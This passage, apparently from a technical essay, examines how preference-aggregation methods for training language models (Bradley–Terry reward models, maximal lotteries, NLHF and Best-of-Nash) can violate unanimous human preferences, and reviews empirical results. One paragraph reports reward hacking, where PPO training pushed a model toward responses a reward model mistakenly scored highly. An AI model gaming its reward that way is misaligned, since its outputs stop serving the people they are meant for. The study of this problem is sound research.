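Reversing unanimous preferences can't do much damage if they are rare. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses. All four gave the same verdict, which could be a tie, on about 21% of pairs. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other on only 27.6% of pairs. On 9.2% of those, the experts chose one response and the crowdworkers chose the other. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels could therefore contradict both experts even if it aggregated those labels correctly.

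Agreement is more common on some tasks. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared pairs of research reports and all chose the same one in 57.8% of 5,651 pairs. Some datasets have too few labels for agreement to mean much. Every preference looks unanimous when a pair has only one label, and two annotators choosing at random would agree half the time. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) has a median of two annotators per training prompt.

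Unanimous agreement is more meaningful when there are more annotators, but it is also rarer. If each annotator independently has a 95% chance of preferring x, three annotators all prefer it 86% of the time, and a hundred all prefer it 0.6% of the time.

Noise also hides agreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and picked the same side only 68% of the time. If each choice matches a person's settled preference with probability p, the two choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 68% corresponds to p = 0.8. At that rate, five people who all prefer x would give identical labels only about a third of the time. But noise can't explain all disagreement. Zhang and colleagues examined disputed pairs by hand and traced most of the disputes to causes such as length, format or an ambiguous prompt.

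Some developers filter labels in a way that makes agreement look more common. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Nvidia's dataset of 40,476 comparisons, three to five annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues kept the three scores closest to one another, dropped the pair if even these differed by more than two points, and rounded their average to get the label. They left ties out of reward-model training. Suppose five annotators give scores of 2, 2, 2, −2 and −3. The filter keeps the three 2s, so the pair looks unanimous even though two of the five disagreed.

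If all annotators prefer the same response, their scores differ by at most two points, so this procedure keeps the pair and the label has the right direction. The procedure also removes some disputed pairs. Disputed pairs limit the weights, so removing some of them may make reversals less common, but only by ignoring some of the people who disagreed.

### Principles as voters

Written principles conflict less often than people do. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare pairs of responses from two safety datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each of 21 principles that another project had collected from the public, GPT-4o judged which response followed the principle better, or chose neither. The principles conflicted on only 15–20% of pairs. The other pairs had either a consensus, meaning that at least one principle favoured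 a response and none opposed it, or no principle that favoured either response. Such a consensus can rest on one principle, so it is much weaker than agreement among 21 people.

Buyl and colleagues also tested trained reward models against the consensus:

| | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| **human labels contradict the consensus** | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| **three reward models contradict it** | 21–23% | 13–18% |

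These rates are far higher than the 2.24% in the Habermas data, but the two aren't comparable because these reward models were trained on human labels rather than on the principles' verdicts. On HH-RLHF, the reward models agreed with the consensus more often than the labels did, perhaps because fitting a model averages out some careless choices. Many of the contradictions probably arose because annotators had priorities other than these 21 principles, or because GPT-4o misapplied a principle. Testing aggregation would require training the reward model on the principles' verdicts.

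In a public account of its constitution, which Buyl and colleagues quote, Anthropic described drawing one principle at random to judge each comparison used in training. Over many comparisons, the vote shares approach what they would be if every principle had judged every pair. A Bradley–Terry reward with shared weights can therefore reverse a preference that all the principles agree on, as it can with human annotators.

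If a judge model scores each response on every principle and the reward is the sum of these scores with positive weights, the reward respects every unanimous preference, as does a reward that averages the annotators' own weights. In the earlier example with c and c′, if the two groups are treated as principles with weights 2/3 and 1/3, c′ scores 0.01 and c scores 0 on both, so the weighted sum puts c′ 0.01 above c. The Bradley–Terry reward fitted to the pooled comparisons put c′ 0.0012 below c.

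This guarantee applies directly when developers have a judge model score responses on a list of criteria, called a rubric, and train the language model on the weighted total. Someone has to choose the weights, and a criterion scored out of 100 will dominate one scored out of 5 unless the weights correct for the difference in scale. The judge can still make mistakes on single criteria. But if every criterion favors one response over another, conflicts between criteria on other responses can't reverse that preference. If developers instead train a separate reward model to imitate the totals, its shared parameters could reintroduce such reversals.

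Extra steps can also break the guarantee. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a method that averages two judge models' ratings of each response. If the two ratings differ too much, the response instead gets the average reward of the undisputed responses to the same prompt. Suppose the judges rate response x at 5 and 2, y at 3 and 1, and z at 1 and 1, and a difference of three points is too large. Both judges rate x above y, but x gets 1.5, the average for y and z, while y gets 2. The judges apply the same rubric, so a large difference may only mean that the ratings are unreliable, and ignoring them is reasonable. If the judges represented different principles, the same step would override a preference they share.

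### Small errors under strong optimisation

A reversal in the reward does harm only if it changes what the language model writes. With a KL penalty of weight τ = 0.1, the reversal of 0.0012 would raise the odds of the worse response by about 1%, while one of 0.1 would multiply them by 2.7. A smaller τ would magnify both effects. For this reason, Halpern and colleagues warn that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward can become large in the policy.

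If a system instead draws several responses and returns the one with the highest score, it can return a response people like less, even if that response scores only slightly higher. How much this matters depends on how strongly people prefer the other response, which the difference in scores doesn't measure.

Majority labels can add to the problem. Fang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels produce larger reward differences than models trained on vote shares. Doubling every difference changes the policy as much as halving τ, so a developer who switches to majority labels without changing τ also optimises harder.

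In experiments by Fang and colleagues, the two kinds of reward model did about equally well at choosing the best of several responses. When they used each kind to train a small language model with PPO, the majority-label version soon led to worse responses, as judged by a larger reward model. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which training favors responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The larger differences in reward may have contributed.

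The decline was in overall quality, so it may have had nothing to do with unanimous preferences. It does show that two reward models can look equally good at choosing among ordinary responses and still differ once a language model is trained to maximize their scores. Counts of reversals among existing responses, like those from the Habermas data, could miss errors that appear only under such training. It would be more informative to sample responses from the language model before and after training, have the annotators or principles compare them, and count how often training made a response more likely relative to one that they all prefer.

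## Does the efficiency of maximal lotteries survive training?

The efficiency theorem for maximal lotteries assumes that every pair's margin is known and that the policy can be any distribution over a fixed list of responses, but training meets neither assumption. The Bradley–Terry reversals also came from missing comparisons or shared weights, so a fair test has to put maximal lotteries under the same limits.

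### Missing comparisons

Suppose again that the three annotators of the running profile compare only b with c, c with d, and d with a. Bradley–Terry then scores b highest and a lowest, although everyone prefers a to b. To compute a maximal lottery from these data, one needs some margin for the other three pairs. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, set the margin of a pair that nobody has compared to zero, as if it were a tie. The conditions for a lottery p to break even against a, b, c and d are then, in that order,

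$$p(d)\ge 0,\qquad -p(c)\ge 0,\qquad p(b)\ge p(d),\qquad p(c)\ge p(a).$$

By the second condition, *c* has probability zero. The fourth condition then implies that *a* also has probability zero, and the third that *b* has probability at least 1/2. So every maximal lottery fails Pareto efficiency here, much as Bradley–Terry does.

Now let the annotators compare a with b as well. All three choose a, so the margin is 1, and the first two conditions become

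$$p(d)\ge 3p(b),\qquad 3p(a)\ge p(c).$$

Since p(b) must still be at least p(d), both are zero. The maximal lotteries now divide the probability between a and c, with a quarter to a half on a, and all of them are SD-efficient. Bradley–Terry ranks b above a unless annotators compare the two at least a third as often as the other pairs. For the maximal lottery, one comparison is enough, because a margin doesn't depend on how many comparisons it comes from.

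That also has a drawback, because one careless label then counts as much as a thousand careful ones. If the only recorded comparison of a with b has the wrong label, b again gets at least half the probability. With the other margins unchanged, b also gets at least half whenever fewer than two thirds of the recorded labels for this pair favour a.

The rescue of a is also only one example, and no theorem says that comparing the unanimous pair is enough. Suppose eleven annotators hold the same three rankings: three rank a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d, five rank d ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c, and three rank c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ b. They compare a with b, b with c, c with d, and d with a, equally often. The margins are 1, 5/11, 1/11 and 5/11. The conditions against b and d force a and c to zero, and the other two become

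$$\tfrac{5}{11}\,p(d)\ge p(b),\qquad 5\,p(b)\ge p(d).$$

Response b therefore gets a probability between 1/6 and 5/16, even though all eleven annotators prefer a to b and the data include that comparison. This happens because the data don't compare b with d, which annotators would prefer by eight to three. Free Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the same data put a first and b last, 1.08 points behind. When pairs are missing, either method can follow a unanimous preference that the other violates.

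### Different people judging different pairs

Sampling annotators harms efficiency much less than sampling pairs does. The efficiency proof sums over annotators and works with any positive weights. If each person in a sample ranks every response without ties, a lottery that is maximal for the sample is SD-efficient for the whole population, even if the sample is a single person. Any other lottery that was better for everybody would also be better for the people in the sample, which the proof rules out.

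In many datasets, though, different people judge different pairs, so the estimated margins may not match those of any group of people. In the earlier case where a randomly chosen annotator labels each of the six pairs in the running profile, the labels produce a three-way cycle that includes b with probability 8/27, and the maximal lottery then gives b a probability of 1/3. On average, b gets 9.9% of the probability.

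If a policy instead always gives the response with the highest penalised Bradley–Terry score and breaks ties at random, it gives b 7.8% of the time. So maximal lotteries do slightly worse than Bradley–Terry in this example. More labels per pair would help both methods, since each favours a over b once the margins are accurate.

### Margins estimated from model rankings

Khalaf and colleagues study a related instability in public rankings of language models. On LMArena, users see responses from two models and vote for the better one. The usual leaderboard fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. A maximal lottery instead assigns each model a probability, and in the votes they studied, nearly all the probability went to one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model had the best record overall but did less well with users writing in some languages.

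They illustrate the problem with three models and two groups of users. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3. Among Spanish speakers, model 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. Every margin within each group is 0.6. If English speakers are 51% of the users, model 1 beats model 2 easily and model 3 narrowly, so it gets all the probability. If they are 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and about half the probability moves away from model 1. The lottery then gives models 1 and 3 about 49.5% each and model 2 the remaining 1%.

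Their alternative, a robust lottery, maximises the worst result over a range of plausible mixes of users. They computed lotteries on part of the votes and tested them on the rest. Win rates on the two parts differed by about 6% for the maximal lottery and about 2% for the most cautious robust lottery.

This instability affects who wins but need not affect efficiency. In the English and Spanish example, both lotteries are efficient for the two groups, because a lottery that did better in one group and no worse in the other would beat them in any mix that includes both groups. But on LMArena each vote comes from one user with one prompt, so different users judge different pairs of models on different questions. The efficiency guarantee then fails for the same reason as with one label per pair.

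### Policies that give every response some probability

A language model trained with a KL penalty keeps some probability on every response its reference model can produce, which can make its policy inefficient. In the example of the four annotators who all prefer a coin toss between e and f to one between g and h, e and f tie, g and h tie, and e and f each beat both g and h by three to one. Unconstrained Bradley–Terry scores reproduce these shares exactly by placing e and f ln 3 ≈ 1.10 above g and h. With a uniform reference and a penalty weight of 1, the policy is proportional to exp(r), where r is the score, so e and f get weight 3 each and g and h get weight 1 each. Together, g and h get a quarter of the probability, which all four annotators would prefer to see split equally between e and f.

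NLHF has the same problem. With a penalty, its policy satisfies

$$\pi(x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(\tilde P(x\succ\pi)/\tau\big),$$

where P̃(x ≻ π) is the chance that people prefer x to a response drawn from π. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often without always choosing the best. Whatever the opponent does, e and f win 25 percentage points more often than g and h. At τ = 0.25, e and f are therefore e^1 ≈ 2.7 times as likely as g and h, which together get 27%.

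Neither policy is SD-efficient. If either model wrote e and f whenever it would have written g or h, all four annotators would get a response one place higher in their rankings about a quarter of the time. For a general penalty weight τ, the probability of g and h together is

$$\frac{1}{1+3^{1/\tau}}\ \text{ for Bradley–Terry},\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{1/(4\tau)}}\ \text{ for NLHF}.$$

Both approach zero as the penalty vanishes, so both policies approach efficiency. The two penalty weights are on different scales, so the extra two percentage points for NLHF aren't meaningful. At τ = 0.228, NLHF gives exactly the Bradley–Terry policy with weight 1. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) proves that the penalised game reduces to ordinary reward maximisation when the pairwise payoffs are differences between scores, as they are here. NLHF's bound on distortion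 still holds under the penalty, but its efficiency doesn't.

### An equilibrium among the policies a network can produce

A maximal lottery breaks even or better against every distribution over responses. Training can at best find a policy that does so against every other policy the network can produce, which is a weaker requirement. Suppose a network can't tell a from b in the running profile and always gives them the same probability. Its best policy in the game gives a and b probability 1/6 each, and c and d 1/3 each. No other policy that gives a and b equal probability beats it on average, but always answering a beats it by a margin of 1/6. Everyone would also be better off if b's probability went to a.

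There seems to be no published extension of the efficiency theorem to restricted policies, but part of the proof still works. If the network could produce another policy that was better for everybody, that policy would beat the equilibrium on average, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium. So the equilibrium is efficient among the policies the network can produce, as long as the game uses people's true preferences.

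A linear Bradley–Terry reward doesn't offer even that. In the earlier example where a′ is a near-copy of a, the fitted reward always picks a, although everyone prefers a′ and another linear reward would have picked it. If the game is instead between policies that each follow some linear reward, a′ is the Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium always picks it. I think this is the strongest argument for maximal lotteries under shared parameters.

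The point has two weaknesses. First, an equilibrium may not exist within the class. If each available policy always gives one response and majorities form a cycle, every policy loses to another. Mixing several policies solves this, and the original theory of self-play training relies on such mixtures, but developers normally deploy a single model.

The second weakness is more serious, because NLHF doesn't have access to people's true preferences either. It usually trains against a preference model, a network that takes two responses and predicts what share of people prefer the first. If that prediction depends only on a weighted sum of the differences in features, the preference model is the linear Bradley–Terry model. In the example with a′, it predicts that a beats every other response, so the maximal lottery of its predictions always returns a. Preference models can be much more flexible,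 but they are typically fitted by maximum likelihood with shared weights, like reward models. The efficiency theorem doesn't guarantee that the lottery will respect a unanimous preference if the preference model predicts that preference wrongly.

### How much error the guarantee tolerates

Efficiency degrades gradually as errors move a policy away from equilibrium. Suppose the policy loses to its strongest opponent by an average majority margin of at most δ. If another lottery is better for everyone, its advantage is also at most δ, averaged over annotators who each compare one draw from it with one from the policy.

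Showing that a trained policy is close to equilibrium is much harder. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, point out that a policy may concentrate on a response whose lead is within the estimation error, so a small correction to the estimates could reverse it. Their remedy resembles the robust lottery. Training looks for the policy with the best worst case when an adversary chooses both the rival policy and preference probabilities within a set distance of the estimates.

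Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, bound the effect of such errors for a method that needs no fine-tuning. Their method, Best-of-Nash, draws N responses from a base model, asks a preference model about every pair, and draws the answer from the maximal lottery over the list. In the notation above, they prove that

$$\delta\;\le\;3\,\varepsilon\,C,$$

where ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs from the base model, and C is one divided by the probability of the base model's rarest response. They also construct cases in which no method can do better than about a third of εC, so the dependence on both quantities is real.

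For language models the bound is too weak to use. C is at least the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text of any length. The theorem also requires N to be at least 4C·log(2/ε). With ε = 0.1 and the 64 samples used in most of the experiments, the base model could have only about five possible responses. But the lower bound does show where the risk is. The preference model's average error over the base model's usual responses is weak evidence of how it judges a response the base model rarely writes.

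### How the game-based methods perform

The first NLHF experiments date from December 2023. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), one version of Munos and colleagues' method won 59.8% of comparisons with an RLHF model on text summarisation. Swamy and colleagues introduced the self-play approach in January 2024.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) tests a later method, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO). In each of three rounds, the model writes five responses to a prompt, and GPT-4o scores these and one response of its own from 0 to 6. The model then trains on pairs with clearly different scores, using the same loss as direct preference optimisation (DPO). The evaluation used the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as both opponent and judge and a statistical correction for response length. Llama 3.1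 8B Instruct's win rate rose from 31.7% to 45.3% with DNO, against 37.0% with DPO on a fixed dataset. Mistral 7B Instruct's win rate rose from 6.8% to 18.4%, against 7.1% with DPO.

We can learn little about maximal lotteries from these gains. GPT-4o gives each response one score, so the preferences used in training can't form a cycle within a prompt, and the ideal policy gives the response that GPT-4o scores highest. The improvement over DPO probably comes more from using fresh responses in each round and GPT-4o's own answers. Removing those answers, removing data from earlier rounds, or training only on pairs where GPT-4o's answer won each lowered the score by six to ten points. The responses also became longer, more than five times as long for Mistral, and the length correction may not remove all of that advantage. Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration once, in 2024, and say that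 the theory's guarantees don't apply to the practical algorithm.

They also quote published AlpacaEval results for models built on Llama 3 8B. A game-based method, INPO, reached 42.6%, while SimPO, which assumes a Bradley–Terry reward, reached 44.7%. SimPO started from a stronger version of the model, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better, but it gives no sign of a large advantage for the game-based method.

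Hosseini and colleagues come closest to comparing the two methods under the same conditions. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-4B on the same HelpSteer2 comparisons, one as a Bradley–Terry reward model and the other as a preference model. They then used each to select from 128 responses generated by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the selected response with the one human annotators had preferred, with each pair presented in both orders. The Bradley–Terry selection won 64.0% of the time and the preference model's selection, made with Best-of-Nash, won 68.0%, compared with 47.0% for a random response. Their main experiments used 100 prompts per dataset. If this one did too, the difference between the two methods is four prompts and could easily be chance.

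A second test separates the voting rule from the model that supplies the preferences. Using one preference model for both rules, Hosseini and colleagues compared Best-of-Nash with choosing the response that has the highest Borda score among 64:

| dataset | random response | highest Borda score | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TLDR (summaries)** | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| **HelpSteer2** | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
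| **UltraFeedback** | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

The two rules differ by only one to three points. In 73.8% of the sets of 64 responses examined, the Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner according to the preference model, so both rules returned the same response. This suggests that much of the gain over a single reward model, if it is real, comes from predicting preferences pair by pair, and less from how the rule handles cycles. However, pairwise prediction takes more compute. With 128 responses, Best-of-Nash needs 8,128 pairwise predictions, while a reward model needs 128 scores.

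In their last comparison, fine-tuning towards the equilibrium did worse than applying it to a fixed list of responses. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for one epoch with Nash-MD, the method of Munos and colleagues, which raised its win rate from 34.2% to 41.5%. Using the same preference model to choose among 64 responses from the untrained model raised it to 50.5%, so fine-tuning achieved less than half the gain. More training might narrow the gap.

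Ahmed and colleagues compared their robust method with Nash-MD on summaries, and outside judge models preferred the robust method in five of six configurations. Cai and Zheng describe another method that trains against several different opponent models. It outperformed NLHF in its developers' tests but, as they point out, training against different opponents no longer solves the original game. So a higher win rate can come from moving away from the equilibrium that the efficiency theorem is about.

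### Win rate is not efficiency

Neither these experiments nor the colour experiments of Maura-Rivero and colleagues measured efficiency, and a high win rate doesn't show that a policy is efficient. In the running profile, a model that always answers b wins two thirds of its comparisons with one that always answers c, although everyone prefers a to b. Most of the newer experiments rely on one judge model at a time. If that judge's preferences are consistent, there is no disagreement for a voting rule to resolve, and a policy is efficient exactly when it always gives one of the judge's favourite responses.

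Best-of-Nash would make a direct test fairly easy because it works with a fixed list of responses. Several judge models could each rank the same 64 responses by a different written principle. If a policy always gives one response, the test only needs to check whether another response on the list is better under every principle. If a policy randomises, a linear program can search for another lottery that is better under every principle, including improvements that no single response offers. One could run the same check on the Bradley–Terry choice, on Best-of-Nash and on a fine-tuned NLHF model. To keep the preference model's errors in the test, the two selection methods should learn from ordinary comparison data, without access to the complete rankings.
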